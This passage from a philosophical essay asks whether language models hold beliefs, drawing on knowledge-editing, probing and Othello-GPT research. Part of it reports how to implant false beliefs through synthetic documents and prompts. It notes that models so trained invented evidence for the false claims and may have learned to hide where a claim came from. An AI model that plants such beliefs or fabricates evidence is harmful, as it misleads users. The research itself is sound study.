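They tested ROME and two other editing methods on four models, from GPT-2 XL, with 1.5 billion weights, to GPT-NeoX, with 20 billion. They counted only edits that had worked on the original question, and only test questions that relied on facts the model already got right. Average accuracy was still only 38 to 66 per cent. The edits almost always carried over to another name for the same subject, but often not to their logical consequences. On questions about those consequences, GPT-J edited with ROME scored 53.8 per cent for random subjects and 5.5 per cent for popular ones, perhaps because a model stores more facts about a popular subject, so more of them have to change. Larger models did better overall.

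A low score can have several causes. Cohen and colleagues examined 200 failures from each of three models edited with ROME. In 20.5 to 27 per cent of them, the model gave its old answer. In the rest, it output something like "unknown" or gave a wrong or irrelevant answer. Where the old answer survived, the edit may have missed the old belief. The model might have stored the tower's country separately from its city, or might have had several ways of retrieving the city, only one of which the edit had changed. Such a failure is evidence of a limit in the editing tool, but only weak evidence about whether the model's beliefs form a network.

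Changes in other answers don't necessarily show a network of beliefs either. *CLaRE-ty Amid Chaos* (2026) examines 11,427 facts and finds that edits can disturb facts far from the one edited. The overlap between a model's internal representations of two facts predicted these disturbances better than an earlier measure did. The disturbances are more like the confusion of similar animals in semantic dementia than like reasoning, because two facts can have overlapping representations even if neither follows from the other. An edit supports holism only if it changes the answers that should change, and in the right direction.

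*Circuit-Diff* (2026) traces the change from Paris to Rome in the Eiffel Tower example through a model's internal features, which are patterns of activity that respond to particular kinds of text. Features connected with French history disappear and ones connected with Roman history, mythology and the Church appear, so the change affects more than one word. But a model that only associated "Rome" with popes and emperors could show the same pattern without drawing any conclusion about the tower.

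Most of the models in the 2023 experiments are now old. *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) repeats 100 of the edits about popular subjects on newer models of a different design. In the fairest comparison, one of these models scored 0.33 on logical consequences and another scored 0.50, but these scores come from only nine and eight edits respectively.

### Comparing a model with an ideal reasoner

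Hase and colleagues avoided the problem of many possible worlds by inventing a small world in which they could calculate the right answer. They took people, places and facts from Wikidata and decided which facts would depend on which others, so that where someone studied, for instance, affects what job they are likely to have. They then trained a model with 83 million weights from scratch on sentences about this world.

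For comparison, they used an ideal reasoner that follows the laws of probability. It works out how likely a person is to have a given job by considering every school they might have attended:

P(job) = sum over schools of P(job | school) × P(school)

Suppose 70 per cent of people from an architecture school become architects, compared with 10 per cent from the only other school. If the reasoner gives Arthur a 2 per cent chance of having attended the architecture school, the chance that he is an architect is

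0.02 × 0.7 + 0.98 × 0.1 = 0.112.

New evidence that raises the first figure to 95 per cent raises the chance that he is an architect to

0.95 × 0.7 + 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.67.

The reasoner becomes much more confident, but not certain, that Arthur is an architect. This standard can therefore test consequences that an edit makes likely but does not guarantee.

The researchers edited the model by briefly training it on each new fact, while tightly restricting how its weights could change. The model learned the new facts, but where one should have changed the most likely answer to a related question, it gave the new answer only 1 per cent of the time. In one case, they taught it a new fact about where a woman called Grace Stone Coates had studied. Her most likely occupation should then have changed from Hollywood producer to politician, but the model did not make this change. Nor did it come to accept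 the sentence saying that the new fact was true.

Hase and colleagues point out that a failure like this could have three sources. The editing method may be poor, the model may be unable to keep its beliefs consistent, or it may have learned to reproduce its training texts without having any consistent beliefs. In their experiment, the method can't be the only problem, because the model's probabilities for "and", "or" and "not" sentences broke the laws of probability even before the edits. The model was also very small, and it had memorised more than 90 per cent of the 100,000 facts in its training data. It could name Grace's job without using any information about her education, so training did little to make it connect the two.

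Ordinary pretraining doesn't teach a model to revise one belief when another changes, since the texts stay the same throughout. Hase and colleagues therefore doubt that a few more steps of predicting words would trigger any ability it has to revise its beliefs. Suppose a surgeon altered a few connections in a woman's brain so that she said "Rome" whenever someone asked where the Eiffel Tower was. If she still said it was in France, we would blame the operation before concluding that her beliefs had never formed a network. So a change that spreads sensibly is better evidence about a model than one that doesn't spread.

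### Teaching a false fact through invented documents

A less targeted method is to train the model on documents that treat a false claim as true. Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, had a language model describe a world in which the claim was true, and then write news articles, textbook passages and other documents set in that world. For each of 24 false claims, they separately trained Llama 3.3, a model with 70 billion weights, on 40,000 of these documents mixed with 40,000 ordinary web pages. They compared the results with those of direct editing and of stating the claim in the model's instructions.

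One false claim was that people normally bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. To see how far it spread, the researchers asked the models to write code for a smart oven, describe safety rules in a commercial bakery and estimate what bakeries spend on maintaining equipment. Models that had learned the claim from documents usually used it in these tasks, but directly edited models did not do so reliably. A false claim about gravity even affected a model's estimate of how likely astronomers were to find planets around other stars.

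These results show that a change to a model's weights can spread widely, so the poor results of direct editing do not show that models lack a network. But the model may have read some of the consequences in the documents instead of working them out, because the description of each invented world included background, supporting reasons and possible implications. The researchers included this detail partly to settle questions that a bare claim leaves open, such as who built the tower. To find out how much the model inferred, they would have to leave certain consequences out of every document and test the model only on those.

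Slocum and colleagues also tested whether the false beliefs survived a challenge. They told the models that their training had included something false and asked them to answer from first principles, or had another model argue with them over four turns. Most beliefs learned from documents survived, but some that contradicted basic knowledge did not. Giving Qwen3-32B more time to reason made little difference. Probes of the models' internal activity usually classed the implanted claims as true, although stricter probes could distinguish all but the most plausible ones from real knowledge.

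Some of the beliefs showed up in some tasks but not in others. One model had learned that gravity weakens with the cube of distance instead of the square. It used this law to solve physics problems, but could identify the same claim as false when asked to find mistakes in a text. The post *How can you tell if you've instilled a false belief* describes models as having a collection of belief-like tendencies instead of crisp beliefs that researchers can easily check. An interpretationist could reply that a person's belief is also a collection of tendencies, and that the tendencies have to fit together. In this case they don't fit together well enough to say simply that the model believes the law.

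Smaller models have shown a different problem. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* uses probes to test whether a model trained on documents saying that astronomers discovered a new planet in 2025 also becomes more confident that astronomy textbooks will change in 2026. A model with 3 billion weights consistently changed related beliefs in the expected direction, but it also changed beliefs that should have stayed the same. A model with 8 billion weights left those beliefs alone more reliably but did not always change the related ones. Neither model both updated related beliefs and left the others alone, as a network of beliefs should.

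### Telling a model something in conversation

An experimenter can also tell the model that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, without changing any weights. Cohen and colleagues got their best results this way. On the edits about random subjects, LLaMA scored 82.5 per cent on average when the new claim was in its prompt and 48.7 per cent when they used ROME to edit its weights. So the model could work out many consequences of a claim in its prompt, even when editing its weights did not produce them. But the prompts began with "Imagine that", and someone who imagines the tower in Rome can say that it would be in Italy without believing that it is.

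Slocum and colleagues found the same gap between using a claim and believing it. They had another model write 20 persuasive sets of instructions for each false claim and used the most effective one. The tested model then applied the claim in many tasks, but often abandoned it when challenged. This suggests that it kept its old belief and accepted the new claim only for the purpose of the conversation, as Friedman and Duede's lawyer accepts that her client is innocent.

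*What Bayesian Updating Presupposes* (2026) points out, however, that changing an answer under challenge does not prove that a model is irrational or has no beliefs. To show either, we would need to know what else the model believed, what it took the challenge to be evidence for, and whether its answers faithfully reported its beliefs. For example, a model whose instructions put the tower somewhere else may have good reason to change its answer when a user says that an encyclopedia puts it in Paris.

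Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, tried to close the gap between the two methods. They trained one model on documents about thousands of false claims, with each claim in a marked part of the prompt before the documents about it. They then put new claims in the same place to see whether the model would treat them as its own knowledge. An answer counted only if the model acted on the claim without mentioning that it came from the prompt. On simple questions, the rate of such answers rose from 0.09 for the original Qwen3-8B to 0.65 after training on 100 claims and 0.86 after 10,000.

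The original model often went along with a claim, but nearly always mentioned its source. After training, the model would dismiss the truth as outdated and invent evidence for the false claim. It was still more likely to give up the claim under pressure than a model that had learned that one claim from documents. Sutradhar and Roger then rewarded the model for acting on claims without mentioning the prompt. This raised its scores on some tests, but as they acknowledge, it may only have taught the model not to mention a claim's source. Rewarding a behaviour that researchers use as a sign of belief makes that behaviour weaker evidence of belief.

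### Facts that no document states

In most of these experiments, researchers gave the model the new fact directly. In *Connecting the Dots*, Treutlein and colleagues (2024) had the model infer it instead. They trained GPT-3.5 on statements about the distances and directions between known cities and cities given made-up names, for example that "City 50337" was 16,900 kilometres from Sydney. City 50337 was Paris, but the researchers never told the model this. One distance places a city on a circle, a second usually narrows it to two points, and a third usually settles which one it is. The researchers used only known cities at least 2,000 kilometres from the unnamed one, so that the model could not answer by picking a near neighbour, and they added small errors to the distances.

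The models were trained on distances to five such places. When asked for a place's real name, they gave the right one 56 per cent of the time on average. They also answered questions about food, which this training never mentioned. Given a choice between the right dish and dishes from neighbouring countries, they gave the right one an average probability of 57 per cent. These results are far from perfect, but a model that had only learned which numbers followed "City 50337" would not be expected to associate it with French food.

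The model did much worse when the researchers put up to 200 of the statements in its prompt instead of training it on them. They did not let it write out its reasoning, which might have helped. Still, Cohen and colleagues found the opposite, that telling a model a fact worked better than changing its weights. A prompt seems to work well when it states the fact and the model only has to apply it, but training can do better when the model has to combine thousands of small pieces of evidence.

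This experiment comes closer than the others to testing what gives a concept its content. The model had only statements relating "City 50337" to other places, with nothing directly connecting the name to Paris. On Jackman's account, the name refers to Paris because that makes most of those statements true, which is how a holist would expect a new name to get its content.

An atomist can explain the result differently. The model had read about Paris long before, so it may already have had the concept PARIS and only learned a new name for it. Similarly, a detective may use a hundred beliefs to work out that the burglar is the butler, but those beliefs do not give her the concept of the butler, because she already had it. To answer the atomist, a holist would need an experiment in which scattered facts gave a model a concept it did not already have under another name.

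## Evidence from inside the networks

The models that worked out where City 50337 was had already been trained on text about Paris. A network trained only on lists of moves in a board game has no earlier concepts to draw on, so if it represents the board, it must have learned to do so from the lists. Its choice of moves can't show whether it does, because it may just have learned which moves tend to follow which. Researchers can find out more by testing whether its activations, the temporary patterns of activity that each input produces, carry information about the board, and whether the network uses that information.

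### Reading an internal state and changing it

Smoke carries information about fire because fire is more likely where there is smoke. A network's activations can carry information in the same way, and researchers test for it with a probe. They run many inputs through the network, record the activations in one layer, and label each with the correct answer to a question about its input. They then train a simple classifier, the probe, to predict the labels from the activations alone.

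The simplest kind of probe multiplies each number in the activation vector by a weight and adds up the results. If the vector is (3, 1) and the weights are (1, −1), the score is 3 − 1 = 2, and a positive score might mean the word is plural. The weights define a direction in the space of activations, and vectors that lie further in that direction get higher scores.

A successful probe shows that the information is in the network's activations, but not that the network uses it. Goldstein and Levinstein give the example of a board game, where a probe might recover only the list of moves from the activations, learn the rules during its own training, and work out the position itself.

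To test whether a model uses a representation, researchers change the activations that encode it and check whether the output changes as expected. After "I ate these", a language model should give "apples" a higher probability than "apple". If researchers edit its representation of "these" from plural to singular and the model then gives "apple" the higher probability, it was probably using that representation. Millière and Buckner report an experiment of this kind, in which erasing information about grammatical number made a model worse at matching verbs to their subjects.

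*Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* (Herrmann and Levinstein, 2024) explains that the philosopher Jacqueline Harding also requires a representation to be capable of being wrong. The edited model meets this condition because it treats a plural word as singular.

### Othello-GPT

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a 64-square board. Each new disc must trap some of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a language model, Othello-GPT, on lists of moves such as F5 D6 C3 D3 C4. They gave it no information about the rules or the board. The model learned to give legal moves a high probability, although there are far too many possible games to memorise.

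The square D4 shows why this is hard. It starts with a white disc. In the list above, Black's move to C3 turns that disc black, White's move to D3 turns it white, and Black's move to C4 turns it black again. D4 never appears in the list because nobody plays there, but its colour affects which moves are legal next.

Li and colleagues trained probes to read from the model's activations whether each square was black, white or empty. The probes were wrong only 1.7 per cent of the time. Probes trained on a copy of the model with random weights did much worse, so the accuracy could not have come from the probes alone.

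The researchers then edited the activations. Suppose Black has opened with F5, and we change the model's representation of the disc on D5 from black to white. If the model uses this representation, the moves it favours should change as follows:

| Disc on D5 | Legal replies for White |
|---|---|
| Black, as on the real board | D6, F4, F6 |
| White, after the edit | F3, F4, F6, G5 |

Changing one square can rule out one move and allow two others elsewhere on the board. Li and colleagues found that Othello-GPT's predictions changed to fit the edited board, even when no legal game could have produced that board. The model can't have memorised what to do in such positions, so these edits provide much better evidence than the probes alone.

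However, Friedman and Duede point out that the results depend heavily on how a probe classifies the discs. Neel Nanda and colleagues found that simple probes worked much better when they sorted discs into those of the player about to move and those of the opponent, instead of black and white. The model apparently represents the board using the same division, which people have no trouble understanding but researchers could easily have missed by looking only for black and white.

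Later work suggests that Othello-GPT's model of the board is less unified than the first results implied. Goldstein and Levinstein cite evidence from 2024 that the network also relies partly on a collection of rules of thumb. One such rule might apply only when someone has just played near a particular corner.

In the same year, Keyon Vafa and colleagues proposed a stricter test. If two lists of moves lead to the same position with the same player to move, a model that keeps track of the position should allow the same continuations after both. They found that models could do well on earlier tests and still differ in how coherently they represented the game.

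This matters more to a holist than to an atomist. An atomist can ask of each square separately whether some state is reliably linked to it, and an error rate of 1.7 per cent is good evidence that one is. A holist also wants to know whether the moves at D6, F3 and G5 all depend on one representation of the disc on D5. If the network had a separate rule for each move, each with its own way of registering the disc, changing one rule could leave the others as they were, and there would be less reason to say that any of them was about that disc. The edits show that Othello-GPT has much of this unity, but the rules of thumb suggest that the unity is incomplete. A holist who treats content as a matter of degree can accept both findings.

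Networks can also become more unified as they learn. Nanda and colleagues studied one that learned to add numbers the way we add hours on a clock, where nine plus five is two. At first it memorised the sums in its training data. Later it represented each number as a position on a circle and added by moving round it, which works for any pair of numbers. In Shea's terms, it moved from content-specific transitions towards more general ones.

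Othello, though, is a poor test of whether a network's states can be about anything beyond text. Goldstein and Levinstein observe that its rules are in effect a grammar that allows some lists of moves and forbids others. A state that tracks the disc on D5 could be about a board, or just about which lists are grammatical. Words such as "moon" and "Warsaw" are a better test because people use them to talk about things that exist outside any text.

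### Concepts in models trained on ordinary text

*Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction* (Ningyu Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) reports a test in which language models read a description, such as "Earth's natural satellite", and had to supply the word. People can describe the moon in many ways that share hardly any words, so a model needs more than a link between one phrase and one word. After one example of a description paired with its word, Llama 3, with 70 billion weights, gave exactly the right word for a new description 79.5 per cent of the time. After 24 examples, this rose to 89.5 per cent.

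The researchers then tried to mislead the model by including in the prompt the description they were about to ask about, paired with a meaningless label. When this was the only example, the model copied the label. As they added correct examples of other concepts, it increasingly ignored the label and gave the right word. A holist might see this as support, since the model's answer for one description depended on the others. But the other examples may only have shown that the task was to name what each description fitted, without affecting the concept itself.

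The internal results are more informative. Xu and colleagues measured how similar the model's activations were for each pair of concepts, then compared these patterns of similarity much as Laakso and Cottrell did. The pattern produced by 120 examples in the prompt correlated at 0.800 with the pattern produced by one example, and at 0.970 with the pattern produced by 24. The model therefore arranged its concepts in nearly the same way whichever examples it had read. Across 67 models, those whose arrangement was closer to Llama 3's tended to do better on other tests of language and reasoning, with a correlation of 0.83.

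The arrangement was also fairly close to people's. On a standard set of word pairs, the model's similarities correlated with human ratings at 0.776, compared with 0.464 for FastText, an older system that gives each word a single fixed vector. In another test, people picked the odd one out of three pictures. The model's similarities predicted their choice 52.4 per cent of the time and FastText's 43.5 per cent, compared with 33.3 per cent for guessing.

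Xu and colleagues conclude that human-like concepts can emerge from predicting language, without any grounding in the world. Their evidence supports this for how concepts relate to one another, but it doesn't show what the concepts are about, because the points for months in one network can form the same ring as the points for colours in another. The correlations also don't show that the model uses these similarities when it answers.

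Research at Anthropic in 2025 provides better evidence of use by tracing the internal features through which Claude 3.5 Haiku got from an input to an answer. Methods for finding features don't need labelled examples, so they are less likely than probes to impose the researchers' own categories. According to Goldstein and Levinstein, the same core features were active for the same concept in English, French and Chinese, and language-specific parts of the network handled only the final translation. A feature that responds to a concept in three languages is not tied to any particular word, though it could still be tied to a class of words that translators treat as equivalent.

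Claude also combined facts that it had stored separately. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it activated features for Texas before answering "Austin". When the researchers replaced these with features for California, it answered "Sacramento". This is the kind of recombination that Evans required, and it can't be explained as printing words side by side because it happened inside the network.

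Other studies have found something like maps. In 2021 Mostafa Abdou and colleagues compared the activations that colour words produced in three text-only models with a standard chart of how colours look to people. Words for similar colours tended to produce similar activations, though the match was modest. Roma Patel and Ellie Pavlick gave GPT-3 examples that paired names for reds with the numerical codes computers use for those colours, and it then predicted the codes for blues well. They also rotated the whole colour space, which gave every name a new code but kept the relations among the colours, so the model could not succeed by remembering the usual codes. Wes Gurnee and Max Tegmark trained probes that used Llama 2's activations to estimate where a place is or when an event happened. They also found single units that tracked position or date.

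### When a map is about something

According to structural theories of content, a map represents a city because the marks on it are related to one another as the streets are. Søgaard used this kind of reasoning to argue that some of a model's words refer. Iwan Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, accepts that such theories may be right but argues that a structural match alone is not enough for content.

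Matches are easy to find. Neurons probably differ slightly in colour, and with some ingenuity we could pair a person's neurons with objects around her so that differences in hue matched some relation among the objects, but nobody would conclude that the neurons represented the objects. The match between a model's colour words and real colours might also be a by-product of how people write. People write about turquoise and navy in ways that reflect how the colours look, so a model that had captured only the patterns in their writing would match the colours too.

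The first of Williams's two conditions is causal sensitivity, meaning that later processing must respond to the relations that make up the internal map. The colours of neurons fail this condition, because nothing in the brain responds to them.

A study by Jack Merullo and colleagues gives some evidence that language models can meet it. When a model names the capital of Poland, one of its layers adds a particular vector to the one it has for Poland. Without this addition, the model would output "Poland" instead of "Warsaw". The researchers took the added vector and used it in other prompts, where it often turned "China" into "Beijing" and "Somalia" into "Mogadishu". With made-up vectors of two numbers, the calculation might be

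Poland (7, 2) + capital (0, 4) = Warsaw (7, 6)

China (3, 1) + capital (0, 4) = Beijing (3, 5).

The step from a country to its capital is then the same everywhere on the map. But in 37 per cent of cases the added vector had no effect, so the model must also use other methods. Williams notes that this result concerns one kind of relation, and researchers would have to test separately whether models respond to distances between colours.

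Williams's second condition, success relevance, is that the model must succeed at its task because its internal map matches what it is supposed to represent. Distances in a frog's brain might by chance match the distances between asteroids in another galaxy, but the match would not help explain how the frog catches flies.

A language model's task is hard to identify. Suppose Poland moves its capital to Kraków, but the news spreads slowly and most people go on writing "Warsaw". A model that outputs "Warsaw" fails if its task is to name the capital, but succeeds if its task is to predict what people write. Williams looks to the model's training to decide which task it has, as do Butlin, and Coelho Mollo and Millière. He concludes that a text-only model might represent the world, and that whether any does is an empirical question.

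His conditions are clearly better than counting matches. Editing experiments can establish the first condition, because researchers can change a relation inside the model and observe the effect. Experiments on the network alone cannot establish the second, because the same activations and weights would be compatible with either task.

### Looking for beliefs

A model could have a concept of Warsaw without believing anything about Warsaw. To believe that Warsaw is the capital of Poland, it would have to take this to be true. Herrmann and Levinstein ask what an internal state would have to be like to mark a sentence as true in the way a belief does. They give four requirements, each of which a state can meet to a greater or lesser degree:

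| Requirement | What it demands of the representation |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | On settled questions where the model ought to know the answer, it marks truths as true and falsehoods as false |
| Coherence | It gives opposite verdicts on a sentence and its negation, consistent verdicts on combinations such as "A and B", and the same verdict when the wording changes |
| Uniformity | It works the same way for cities, numbers and every other subject |
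| Use | The model relies on it to produce its output |

The accuracy and coherence requirements come partly from Davidson. Accuracy resembles his principle of charity, and like Davidson's interpreter, researchers should start with easy questions rather than ones about monetary policy. Coherence reflects his view that nothing counts as a belief unless it fits with other beliefs. Both should also help explain why a model performs well. On standard accounts, beliefs guide action, so Herrmann and Levinstein also require that the model use the representation.

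They illustrate use with a thought experiment. A model advises someone going out in the rain to take an umbrella instead of a newspaper or an apple. Researchers then edit the model's internal representation of "umbrellas help keep people dry" so that it treats the sentence as less true. If the model now recommends the newspaper, it was relying on that representation for its original advice. This result would also interest a holist, because the edit changes the model's attitude to one sentence and the test looks for an effect on its response to another.

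Early attempts to find beliefs relied on accuracy alone. In 2023 Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell trained probes to tell true sentences from false ones on six subjects, using 6,084 sentences such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya". They tested each probe on a subject left out of its training, with fairly good results. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, repeated the experiment on a larger model and noticed that the sentences included almost no negations. Their probes correctly classified 81 to 83 per cent of the sentences about scientific facts, depending on the layer. When they added "not" to the sentences, as in "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", the figure fell to between 37 and 41 per cent, below the 50 per cent or so that guessing would have given.

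They then trained new probes on the original sentences and on 550 negated sentences about companies. These probes still got only 53 to 60 per cent of the negated facts right. The first probes had evidently detected something that correlates with truth in simple sentences, such as how often the words appear together. A probe that ignored "not" would have got only 17 to 19 per cent of the negated sentences right, so the new probes were responding to it to some extent. Their mistakes resemble BERT's preference for "bird" after "A robin is not a".

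Scores below 50 per cent need an explanation, and later research suggests one. Lennart Bürger and colleagues found in 2024 that models have two directions connected with truth. One separates true sentences from false ones in general. The other does so for positive sentences but points the opposite way for negative ones. A probe trained only on positive sentences can't tell the two apart, and may combine them. These made-up scores show what happens if the second counts for more:

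| Sentence | General direction | Reversing direction | Total | Probe's verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | 1 | 2 | 3 | True |
| Paris is in Italy | −1 | −2 | −3 | False |
| Paris is not in Italy | 1 | −2 | −1 | False |
| Paris is not in France | −1 | 2 | 1 | True |

The probe classifies both positive sentences correctly and both negative ones incorrectly, although the general direction alone would classify all four correctly. So a probe's failure does not show that the model lacks a representation of truth. Similarly, if a clumsy edit to one belief fails to change others, that does not show that the model's beliefs are unconnected.

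Probes that look only for coherence have a different weakness. In 2022, Collin Burns and colleagues developed a method that uses no labels and looks for a pattern that assigns opposite values to a sentence and its negation. Many patterns besides truth do this, such as "true in the story", since in a given story Sherlock Holmes either lives in Baker Street or doesn't. Levinstein and Herrmann found that this method was fragile too.

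Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark tested for use by asking a model whether a statement was true and changing the part of its activations that seemed to represent truth. This could change the model's answer. Herrmann and Levinstein count this as evidence of use, but want tests on tasks that don't involve asking the model about truth. They also see weak evidence against uniformity in the same research, because the direction for truth seemed to differ between positive and negative statements about cities.

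*LLM Beliefs Are in Their Heads* (Mendozza and Søgaard, 2026) is the most direct test so far of all four requirements. Mendozza and Søgaard trained probes on the main activations of several language models and on single attention heads, and the results from the heads were especially encouraging. Large models did well on accuracy, and pushing their activations along the direction a probe had found reliably changed their behavior. Probes trained on varied data found directions that worked across subjects. Coherence was only moderate. Mendozza and Søgaard conclude that models can have beliefs according to some standard theories, including an undemanding form of functionalism, the view that a state is a belief because of what it does.

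A holist should be cautious about the coherence result. Coherence is the requirement closest to belief holism, and models did least well on it. The requirement also covers only a small part of what Davidson had in mind. A model could give consistent verdicts on "The gun is loaded", its negation and every combination of the two with other sentences, and still have no beliefs about triggers or cartridges. People are not perfectly coherent either, so moderate coherence is compatible with having beliefs. But even a perfect score would not show that a model's beliefs were connected in the way Davidson required.

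Representations of what other people believe have a similar weakness. *Brittle Minds, Fixable Activations* (2024) tests 12 language models on stories like the one about the boy and his chocolate. Their activations contained organised information about who believed what, but changes to the prompt easily disturbed it. Adding a suitable vector to the activations could correct some of the models' wrong answers. The models could therefore use this information, though they did not always use it well without help.

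### Whether the inside can settle the question

If researchers found a state that met all four requirements, whether it showed that the model had beliefs would depend on what beliefs are. Representationalists, such as Fodor, hold that to have a belief is to have an internal state that has content and plays the right part in reasoning and action. For them, finding such a state could settle the question, and a thorough search that found none would be strong evidence that the model had no beliefs, however sensibly it talked.

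Even a representationalist needs more than the activations to know what a state is about. Researchers can train and test probes for truth only on sentences whose truth is well established, and Herrmann and Levinstein point out that most of these are also easy to verify online and widely believed. A state that meant "most experts would accept this" could therefore pass every test for a state that meant "this is true". To tell the two apart, researchers would need cases in which the experts were wrong and the model had access to evidence of their error.

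Interpretationists don't require any such state. Herrmann and Levinstein accept that on many theories a believer needs no internal representation of truth, and that people successfully explained one another's behaviour by their beliefs long before anyone could look inside a brain. They look inside models for practical reasons, and they defend uniformity because it makes a representation useful to researchers. A model that kept track of truth in a different way for each subject would lack uniformity, but an interpretationist would have no reason to deny that it had beliefs.

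Cappelen and Dever argue that evidence from inside a model is neither necessary nor sufficient for finding its mental states. In their thought experiment, as Friedman and Duede report it, people's speech depends on a language module that constrains the brain without being part of its circuits. Someone who studied only the firing of neurons would never find the module, but would need it to explain what people say. The example is less convincing for a language model, because researchers can record every step of its computation and know that nothing else is affecting it. They can still miss a large-scale pattern in billions of small steps, which is a good reason to study behaviour as well.

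Friedman and Duede themselves object that probes are too crude to distinguish belief from acceptance. The lawyer in their example may merely accept that her client is innocent, yet her state could meet most of the four requirements for belief, because it guides what she says in court and fits with the rest of her case. A probe trained on true and false sentences does not test whether a model would drop such a state if the stakes changed.

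An interpretationist still has good reason to care about a system's internal states. What she takes a system to believe depends partly on what it would do in circumstances nobody has tried, and internal states can help her predict that. Knowing how Othello-GPT represents D5 lets us predict its moves on a board that no game could produce. Similarly, if one of the chatbots that agreed under pressure that the earth was flat still represented it internally as round, we could predict that it would give sailing distances that are correct only on a globe. If it did, an interpretationist could say that it had gone on believing the earth was round, but her reason would be the distances it gave rather than the internal representation.
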